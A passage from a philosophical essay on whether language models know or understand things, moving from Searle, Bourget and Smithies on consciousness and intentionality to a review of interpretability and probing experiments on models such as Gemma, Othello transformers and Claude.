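In 1990 Searle linked being about something to consciousness with his connection principle, which holds that any unconscious state that is about something must be accessible in principle to consciousness. His argument starts from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the aspectual shape of the thought. For example, a woman may want to meet the person who wrote her favourite novel but not the man who parks across her drive, even though they are the same man.

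Kirk Ludwig sets out the rest of the reasoning in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* (1993). Searle holds that no description of the woman's behaviour or brain cells can fully capture the way she thinks of the man. But while she is asleep, her wish to meet him consists only of facts about her brain. If those facts don't make it a wish to meet the author, something else must, and Searle thinks the only candidate is the conscious thought that the brain state could produce.

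Ludwig accepts the principle but thinks this argument for it fails. Searle believes that brain processes cause conscious thoughts, including the particular way each thought presents its object. If brain processes can do that for a conscious thought, they might also do it for an unconscious one. Searle can't reply that brain processes can never do this, because that contradicts his own view. If he replies that they can do it only when the person is conscious, he is assuming what he set out to prove.

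A functionalist will doubt an earlier step in the argument. The woman queues at a book signing to meet the author and crosses the street to avoid the man with the car. These differences in what her states make her do seem to be at least a large part of thinking of him in two ways.

The phrase "in principle" also causes trouble. Searle allows that a person could still have a desire that an injury prevents from ever becoming conscious. But most English speakers say "big red ball" and never "red big ball" without being able to state the rule, and Searle denies that they unconsciously follow such a rule if it could never become conscious. If there were people like us except that they were aware of applying the rule, we would seem to have a blockage compared with them, just as the injured person does compared with us. Searle needs to explain why the injured person still has the desire but we don't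 follow the rule.

### Experience as the source of meaning

Some philosophers hold that experience itself determines what our most basic thoughts are about, a view called phenomenal intentionality. An ambiguous sentence such as "The chicken is ready to eat" helps illustrate the idea. It can be about a dinner or a hungry bird, and many people notice that the two readings feel different, although the sounds are the same.

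Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a more ambitious argument in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002). They imagine an ordinary person and a brain in a vat whose experiences match exactly throughout their lives. When both seem to see a picture hanging crooked on a wall, each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there, so the two experiences share some content. The person's surroundings and the brain's have almost nothing in common, so Horgan and Tienson conclude that the shared content comes from the experience.

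On this view, a copy of Davidson assembled by lightning in a swamp would have meaningful thoughts immediately, provided it was conscious, whereas on Millikan's theory it would have none. But a functionalist can also explain what the person and the brain in the vat share, since their inner states might play the same roles. The vat example therefore separates experience from surroundings but not from inner organisation. Experience also does not always settle which individual a thought is about. Two men looking at identical twins may have exactly similar experiences, though one is seeing Anna and the other is seeing Beth. Horgan and Tienson accept that surroundings help to settle this.

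In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici argues against rival theories in which a state represents whatever it carries information about. If they were right, seeing a blue cup would represent the way the cup's surface reflects light. But the cup just looks blue, and nothing in the experience seems to concern reflected light, so she thinks these theories assign the experience the wrong content. Their defenders can answer that people often represent a thing without representing its underlying nature, as a child can think about water without thinking about hydrogen.

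If experience is the source of all meaning, we need to explain how someone in dreamless sleep can still have beliefs. Uriah Kriegel proposes in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that an unconscious state gets its content from how an ideal interpreter would interpret it. The interpreter's own thoughts are conscious, so experience is still the original source. But if a sleeping woman knows her address, even though her belief has its content only because of how someone would interpret it, then we can't conclude that a language model knows nothing just because its states depend on interpreters in the same way.

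### Grasping what one already knows

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes believing something from grasping it. In his example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the risks. Then a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane gives up cigarettes for good. She learns nothing important about the risks that she didn't already believe, but she now appreciates them. On his theory, a person grasps something at a given moment when she has a conscious experience with that thing as its content.

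The theory he opposes is that grasping a proposition is being able to draw the right conclusions from it. One difficulty is how many conclusions a person must be able to draw. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and nobody can draw more than a finite number, so everyone would score zero if we measured the proportion drawn. But this is a problem for one simple measure. A teacher checking whether a pupil grasps the causes of a war doesn't measure that proportion, though she does have to decide which questions matter.

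Bourget's examples are more persuasive. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who had no colour vision, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him "to understand the true nature of colours". Such a person might draw more correct conclusions about red than most people who can see it. Someone can also know that the volume of the Sun is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres and use the figure in calculations. But Bourget says that changing the exponent to 19 would make no difference to what was running through his mind.

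He adds that 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, while the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. If people grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, the notation wouldn't matter. He concludes that people mostly apply rules to symbols when they work with large numbers. An accountant working out a company's tax is then a little like the man in the Chinese room, but she can still know how much the company owes.

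In a later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget writes that merely believing or knowing something does not require having it in consciousness. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, endorses Bourget's earlier arguments and holds that grasping cannot be a kind of propositional knowledge. So even if they are right about grasping, a machine without experience might know that Paris is in France.

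Alternatively, experience might help produce understanding without being part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is may be right because people can form an adequate inner model of love only by feeling it. The understanding would then consist in the model, which might remain after the feeling had gone. On this view, the question about machines is whether they could acquire such a model in another way.

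### Experience and justification

In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies ties the justification required for knowledge to consciousness. He argues that what a person has reason to believe depends on her conscious experiences and on beliefs she could bring to consciousness as judgments. When a woman sees a cup in front of her, how it looks to her gives her a reason to believe it is there. A machine with a camera but no experiences would lack that kind of reason, however accurate its reports were.

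Smithies draws on blindsight in his case against reliabilism. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, D.B., who reported seeing nothing in half of his visual field after a brain operation. When asked to guess, he could point towards lights there and usually tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Smithies holds that information received this way does not by itself justify a belief, because D.B. has no conscious experience of seeing the line. If D.B. later came to trust his guesses, his reason would be what he had consciously learned about his success rate.

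D.B. lacks more than experience. Without a prompt, he would not use a light in his blind field to find his way or mention it to a friend, so a causal-role theorist can also deny that he knows it is there. A better test is a patient Block imagined in 1995, who has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is a vertical line on his left comes to him as reliably as if he could see it, but without visual experience. He resembles Norman the clairvoyant, and people who think Norman lacks knowledge will probably say the same of him. But BonJour's explanation, that the man has no reason to trust such thoughts, fits both cases and does not depend on experience.

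### The woman asleep

A woman in dreamless sleep knows her address, so knowledge cannot require having an experience at the time. The philosophers who tie the mind to consciousness mostly agree, and explain her knowledge by what could become conscious. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, calls Searle's version a dispositional theory, in which an unconscious state exists as a disposition to produce conscious ones. Bourget similarly says that someone who has seen red still grasps what it is like while sound asleep, because she could bring it to mind when needed.

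This is a reasonable answer, but it is close to a functional account. The state in the sleeping woman's brain involves no experience and counts as knowledge because of what it would cause. The defender of experience adds only that one of those effects must be a conscious thought.

It also has to exclude the address book beside her bed. Opening the book tomorrow would also make her think consciously of her address, but the book knows nothing. A language model's weights likewise cause conscious thoughts in the people who read its answers. The natural reply is that a state must be able to produce conscious thoughts in the system it belongs to, but then we need to know what makes a state belong to one system and not another. Ludwig thinks Searle should have asked a similar question, namely what makes an unconscious state one person's and not someone else's. González Castán (1999), in *The Connection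 Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, argues that Searle's theory gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states.

Whether a machine could meet the requirement depends on whether it could be conscious. Searle thought some machines could be, since he regarded people as biological machines. He also allowed that an artefact with the right causal powers might have experiences, but he denied that running a program would be enough. Chalmers holds that the right organisation would be enough, whatever the system was made of. If he is right, a model's stored information about Paris could be dormant knowledge in a suitably organised machine, like the sleeping woman's knowledge of the address. If no computer can have experiences, nothing stored in one can meet the requirement.

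### The feeling of understanding

People often feel that they understand something when they don't. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, after trying to explain how the devices worked. Chen and colleagues say that such mismatches count against treating the sense of understanding as the basis of understanding.

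Bourget answers that to grasp a proposition is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. He distinguishes this from the pleasant sense of having understood, which someone can have without grasping the proposition.

One of Bourget's own examples shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and he says that he grasped this better when he learned to picture a basketball next to an apple seed. But a basketball is about 24 centimetres across, so on that scale the Earth would be about 2 millimetres across, and an apple seed has several times that volume. Someone who pictures it vividly may feel that she has finally grasped the ratio when she is picturing a considerably smaller one. Bourget allows that such pictures give people only a vaguer version of the exact relation, and he can say that she grasps something slightly different.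 But she would have to do the calculation to discover the error, because attending to her experience would not reveal it.

He also thinks that many of the experiences involved in thinking go unnoticed, because noticing them takes effort and people normally attend to what they are thinking about. He may be right, but then a person's report that she has no such experience is weak evidence that she lacks it, and other people have to judge her grasp of an idea mainly from what she can do with it.

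### A chatbot without experience

Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot called Z that outperforms people on every possible language test. Anyone can inspect its code, weights and training data, and it seems to have no experiences. They call it the chatbot equivalent of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a human but without conscious experience. They ask whether Z understands.

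Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two definitions. A system functionally understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. It consciously understands the task if it also has experiences. Z functionally understands everything people ask of it but consciously understands none of it. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't choose between the definitions. They think researchers who argue about whether language models understand often use different definitions without noticing.

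The case for saying that Z understands is clearest for ordinary subjects, such as how a lock works. Suppose Z teaches a student about locks, notices that she has confused two of the pins, predicts what would happen if one of them were shorter, and designs a better lock when she asks for one. If someone then discovered that Z had no experiences, it would be strange to conclude that it had never understood locks, since the discovery would not reveal anything about locks that Z had missed. Grief and the colour red are harder cases, because the experience is part of the subject. Block supports the general point about cognition, holding that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously.

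But the functional definition is too generous. A thermostat is at least as good as a human expert at keeping a room at 20 degrees, so by this definition it understands the task. Goldstein and Stanovsky consider the objection that Z might be only a huge look-up table. They reply that people can produce an unlimited number of meaningful texts, so no table with a limited number of entries could handle them all. However, a person can read only a limited number of words in a lifetime, so a large enough table, like Block's, could cover every conversation a person could have. One can refuse to credit such a table with understanding because its entries don't affect one another, without asking whether it has experiences.

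### What could show that a machine lacks experience?

Critics say that functional accounts empty the word "know" of meaning. A functionalist can make a similar complaint about the critics' appeal to experience. If Z behaves exactly as a conscious expert would, no conversation with it will reveal a lack of experience. Reading its code won't settle the matter either, unless someone already knows which mechanisms produce experience. It is therefore unclear how a critic could know that Z has no experiences, which is her reason for denying that it understands.

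Some defenders of this view reject the challenge's assumption that experience makes no difference to what a system does. Bourget, as quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, calls consciousness the most "causally potent form of mental activity". If he is right, experience may have detectable effects on behaviour. In a doctoral thesis, Dylan Ludwig (2022) compares what people can do with and without conscious awareness in vision, emotion and social life, and hopes to find functional markers that could guide judgments about artificial systems. Such markers would make the requirement testable, but a machine could then pass the test. If nothing could perform as well as Z without experience, Z's performance would be evidence that it was conscious.

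Such a test faces obstacles. A marker that accompanies experience in humans might occur without it in a machine. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that our limited access to consciousness may make it difficult to decide between competing theories of it. Searle himself looked at both behaviour and construction. He says people credit dogs with minds because they can't otherwise make sense of what dogs do and because dogs have eyes, skin and noses like ours. The comparison helps much less with a machine made of unfamiliar parts.

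Even if no test is possible, the claim that a machine lacks experience can still be meaningful. Nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but there was some number. Searle makes a related point when opponents ask how he knows that other people understand anything. He replies that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows it. "She is in pain" doesn't mean "she is groaning", even if groans are the only evidence anyone has.

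The comparison with Caesar isn't perfect, because a barber could have counted his hairs, but nobody can look inside a machine and check for experiences. The defender of experience will say that she knows from her own case what experience is, so she understands what it would be for something else to have it. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned this kind of reasoning in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he suggested that knowing what "it is five o'clock here" means doesn't tell someone what "it is five o'clock on the Sun" means. His objection is serious for machines very unlike us, but less convincing for a dog with an injured paw.

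The reply about meaning therefore has some force, but it isn't a reason to believe that a particular machine lacks experience. Someone who says that a language model knows nothing because it experiences nothing has to argue both that knowing requires experience and that the model has none. If she also holds that experience makes no difference to what a system does, she can't use the model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks experience.

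## What experiments on language models can and cannot settle

A reliabilist who asks whether a language model knows something has to find out how often it is right, while a causal-role theorist has to find out which of its inner states produce its answers. Researchers can investigate both because they can put thousands of questions to the same model, record the numbers it computes, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. But companies replace their models every few months, and a test score applies only to the models tested.

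### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine whether the same assumption is safe for language models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which this holds:

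if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write incorrect haiku. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person does, and could then pass the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

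"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models released in 2024 or early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

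The generality problem arises again here, because these models defined concepts reliably but used them much less reliably. A reliabilist can say that the models knew the definitions, but it is harder to say that they understood the concepts, because someone who understands what a rhyme is should be able to find one.

The claim that no human would fail in this way needs more support. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at examples of the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not fail that way, but they did not give people the same test. Some of the tasks look difficult. One was to decide whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether a post shows it. A person deaf from birth, who like a text-only model has learned words without hearing them, might also define rhyme perfectly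 and misjudge whether "cough" rhymes with "bough".

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models mark their own work. In one test, a model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. In another, it wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and marked the answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent on both tests.

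| Model | Contradicted itself about its own examples | Marked its own answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 30% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 5% | 43% |

Claude looks more confused than Gemini on examples but less confused on answers. Mancoridis and colleagues regard every wrong mark as a sign of misunderstanding, because either the answer or the mark must be mistaken. But a model that approved every answer would mark half of them wrongly even if it understood the subject, so some of Gemini's errors may come from lenient marking.

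Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how GPT-3.5 failed a variant of a false-belief test. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories such as one about a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn. A child who understands will say that someone who has only read the label expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. This suggested that it had no grasp of what other people believe. But in 2025 another group found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. The model may therefore have failed more because it didn't infer that the person could see the popcorn than because it couldn't reason about beliefs.

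### Answers that a model holds but does not give

A wrong answer can also hide information that the model has. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of how well a model knows a fact. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, give each a score, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

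If K is 1, the model knows the answer perfectly by that way of scoring. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question. The result depends on where the scores come from. They can come from the model's outward behavior, such as how likely it is to generate an answer, or whether it says "true" when asked if the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a small program trained to read something from a model's inner state. The probe in this study multiplied each number in the state by a weight, added up the results and turned the total into a probability that the answer was correct.

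Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
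| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. When answers are ranked by how likely the model is to generate them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, even though it classifies neither as correct because both scores are below a half.

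Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best open measure. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For 7 to 9 per cent of the questions, depending on the counting method, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

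Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions from those in the test, so that it had to get the tested facts from the model rather than learn the answers itself. They also kept the probe simple, because a sufficiently complicated one could do most of the computation needed to find an answer, much as Putnam could find any automaton in a rock by choosing how to group its states.

So the model contained the information, which is enough on the weakest reading of "the model knows". It is not enough for a causal-role theorist, who requires the information to affect what the model does. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but a person in that state usually recognises the word at once when someone offers it. Gemma showed no such recognition when asked whether each proposed answer was correct, and gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the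 same score.

When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 answers from each model, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. But the system using the information was then the model together with the probe. The study also used only one wording of each question, because the experiments were expensive. It therefore doesn't show whether the hidden knowledge would survive the kind of rewording that turned "Berlin" into "Hamburg", which is the definition's most demanding test.

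### Reading a state and changing it

The metal case of a thermostat warms and cools with the room, so an engineer could read the temperature from it. But cooling only the case would not turn on the heating, whereas cooling the metal strip inside would. Probing a language model is like measuring the case, in that it shows that information is present. Intervening on the state that carries the information, like cooling the strip, shows whether the model uses that state.

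The best-known experiments to combine the two methods used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could read from the model's internal state which discs lay on which squares. They then altered that state to represent a different board, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model kept track of the board and used that information to predict moves.

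Probes alone would not have shown this. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may be able to read several descriptions of a situation from the same inner state without showing which one the model uses. In the Othello case, probes gave different results when researchers looked for "black" and "white" discs than when they looked for the current player's discs and the opponent's.

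An intervention can also mislead if it pushes a model far beyond its normal range. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or when an image showed it. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). This shows that the pattern can affect what the model says about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength.

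### Orbits without gravity

Even a state that a model uses may serve only one purpose. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on the turns taxis took through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist. The models also handled detours poorly.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to find out whether a model that predicts orbits acquires Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs tides and falling apples:

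F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It became an excellent Kepler, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

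They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already been using something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted those predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple comparison program that received the masses, positions and velocities.

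The comparison was a little unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. The transformer still had to infer or retain information that the comparison program was given, but that hardly explains why its predictions should not depend on distance.

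This result weakens the inference from good predictions to understanding. The transformer is like a forecaster who can predict exactly where Mars will be next March but not what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass. By Woodward's standard, the transformer does not understand orbits well, although a reliabilist could say it knows where Mars will be.

Training a model to predict may still give it Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the earlier failure to features of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the set-up indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The later study built in three simple assumptions, including that nearby positions are similar and that what happens next depends mainly on the recent past. Its transformers learned Kepler's geometry when given a long stretch of the orbit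 and Newton's forces when given only a short one. Presumably a model given most of an ellipse can predict the next position without computing forces. The researchers chose the assumptions knowing what they hoped to find, but none of the assumptions concerns gravity.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models mostly did badly across the five solar systems tested. Their training data included a great deal of physics, so they could very likely state Newton's law, but the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned forces. A physics student might also fail to recognise them as forces, and five solar systems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

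In the same study, the researchers gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained models on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the models treated two lists of moves alike when both led to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello predicted legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, but it tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.62 out of 1 at telling different boards apart, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.84.

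Another result in the paper suggests that the trained model had learned more than which moves were legal, although the previous result seems to show the opposite. When the researchers trained both transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the one that had learned Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. The list of legal moves doesn't determine which colour has more discs, so the model must have learned something else about the board that it could use for a new task. Whether the model "has" the board therefore depends on which new task researchers use to test it.

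### Recognising a name

Some of the states researchers have found concern the limits of a model's own information. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported patterns in Gemma 2 models that became active for the names of real films or athletes, and others for names unfamiliar to the model. Strengthening the pattern for unfamiliar names made a model decline questions about real people, while strengthening the one for familiar names made it invent details about people who did not exist.

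Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year. The model declined to answer by default, and recognising a name suppressed that default. If it recognised a name but had no further facts about the person, it could answer anyway and make something up.

These findings bear on Sosa's idea of reflective knowledge, which requires some grasp of why one's beliefs can be trusted. A model with a signal of familiarity has something Truetemp lacks, because his thoughts about the temperature come with no indication of whether to trust them. But familiarity is a crude guide. The model can mistake it for knowledge, as a voter might on recognising a politician's name without knowing anything she stands for.

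### A workspace of unspoken words

Titus argued in 2024 that researchers would have to find out which of a model's inner states cause which others before anyone could credit it with understanding. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made the most extensive attempt so far in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran further tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all released in the autumn of 2025.

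They looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer of the network they calculated

J = average of ∂(final state) ÷ ∂(state at this layer),

which measures how much a small change at that layer would change the final state from which the model picks its next token. They took the average over a thousand texts, so that J reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to do in one sentence. With J they could translate an inner state into a ranked list of words.

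When Sonnet read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant", while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku and 70 per cent in Sonnet and Opus.

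The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the spider pattern contained the number 8, so that removing one removed the other. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China each time. A causal-role theorist hopes to find this kind of result, because one change affects many related answers. No single change to Block's table of conversations could do that. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the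 researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

These swaps change which country the model is dealing with, but not what it has stored about any country. To directly test the belief that Paris is in France, an experimenter would change that stored fact and then ask the model where the Louvre is.

Another experiment shows that reading a state is not enough to tell whether the model is using it, because the model may use it in one task and not in another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever they asked it to do. They then replaced the "Spanish" state with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

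A readout can also miss information that a model uses, so finding nothing in it does not show that the information is absent. Given a text with lines of roughly equal length, the model broke its own lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must have tracked length in some other form to break its lines.

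Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. On that theory, many specialised processes in the brain work without our noticing, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain puts it where the other processes can use it. The model's workspace is small, with about 25 word patterns active at a time. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected the model's performance at judging the mood of a text or answering multiple-choice questions. The comparison is limited because the researchers found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through the model's layers once, whereas in the brain it circulates.

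Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they explain that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly because of their questions. This exchange probably improved the report, but it is not a replication by another laboratory.

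### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to sort such findings. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers of it by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of one thing | Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge from "the colored bridge in SF" |
| State of the world | One thing with the facts about it, as they stand now | Linking Michael Jordan with basketball |
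| Principled | Many facts with a rule that covers them | Finding a rule for sums instead of memorising them |

The evidence is strongest for conceptual understanding. The bridge pattern responds to many descriptions of the bridge and affects what the model says, and the swaps of "spider" and "France" show that similar patterns affect output at ordinary strength. The high failure rates that Mancoridis and colleagues found suggest that many concepts in 2024 models were patchier than these.

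The Othello experiments support the idea that a model can understand the state of the world, since the model kept track of a board that changed with every move. Gekhman and colleagues' results give weaker support. They show that a model's inner state can distinguish a true claim from false ones even if the model never states the true one, but not that the model uses it. Linking Michael Jordan with basketball also looks more like knowing a fact, which philosophers usually contrast with understanding. Keeping track of a changing board seems closer to understanding, because each move alters several squares at once and the model has to work out how.

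For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a small model spends a long time just memorising its examples and then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its inner workings usually become simpler at the same time, as if LOOK-UP had turned into EQUATION. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small model that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The model treated numbers as rotations and added them by combining the angles.

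The orbit transformer did not reach this tier in the 2025 experiments, though transformers with better starting assumptions did in 2026. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model may use a principle for one task and a collection of shortcuts for another. Whether a model understands therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a high score on one exam is weak evidence of which mechanism the model will use on the next question.

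The tiers aren't strictly cumulative, since a network that can only do clock arithmetic seems to have reached the top one without tracking the state of any world. The scheme also depends on the view that understanding consists in connections. Bourget thinks that grasping something requires a conscious experience of it, so he could accept every result and still deny that any of these models grasps anything.

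### Reports of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5 ordinarily answered in terms of feelings and sensations. As it answered, "thinking" was among the ten most active words at 58 per cent of the points the researchers examined, and "feeling" at 17 per cent. When they suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a flat, mechanical style. Disturbances of the same size outside the workspace had little effect.

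The same thing happened when the researchers asked the model to imagine a woman opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years. With the workspace suppressed, her story read like a list of events. The suppressed states therefore support writing about experience in general, whoever is supposed to be having it. Similarly, a novelist needs a working brain to describe a drowning sailor's fear, but she doesn't have to be afraid while she writes. So the result doesn't show that the researchers found the model's own experiences and switched them off.

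The workspace experiments are about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything. The experiments are good evidence that a model can be aware of some of what it is doing, in the sense of "aware" that Rapaport found plausible for a computer. Someone who believes that a global workspace is all there is to experience could go further and conclude that the model has experiences. She would still have to decide from her theory whether the missing circulation and separate processors matter, because the model's answers can't settle that question.

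## The charge that the definitions have changed the subject

A critic can accept every experimental result about language models and still object to the words that researchers use to report it. She may distinguish a thin sense of "know", on which a system knows a fact if it meets some functional definition, from the thick sense in which people use the word of one another. Her charge is that functionalists define the thin sense, show that a machine satisfies it, and then draw conclusions that hold only for the thick one. An argument about a chatbot that advises a pharmacy's customers could go wrong in this way:

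1. An adviser knows a fact if it reliably gives the right answer when someone asks about it.
2. This chatbot reliably gives the right answer when someone asks for the largest safe dose of paracetamol.
3. So the chatbot knows the largest safe dose.
4. An adviser who knows the largest safe dose will speak up when a customer plans to exceed it.
5. So the chatbot will speak up when a customer plans to exceed it.

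Line 3 is true in the sense of "knows" that line 1 introduces. Line 4 is plausible only in the ordinary sense, because an adviser can answer direct questions perfectly and still notice nothing when nobody asks. Inferring line 4 from line 3 therefore switches between two senses of the word, a mistake logicians call equivocation. The definition in line 1 is harmless by itself, and someone who stops at line 3 has not equivocated.

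### A program called UNDERSTAND

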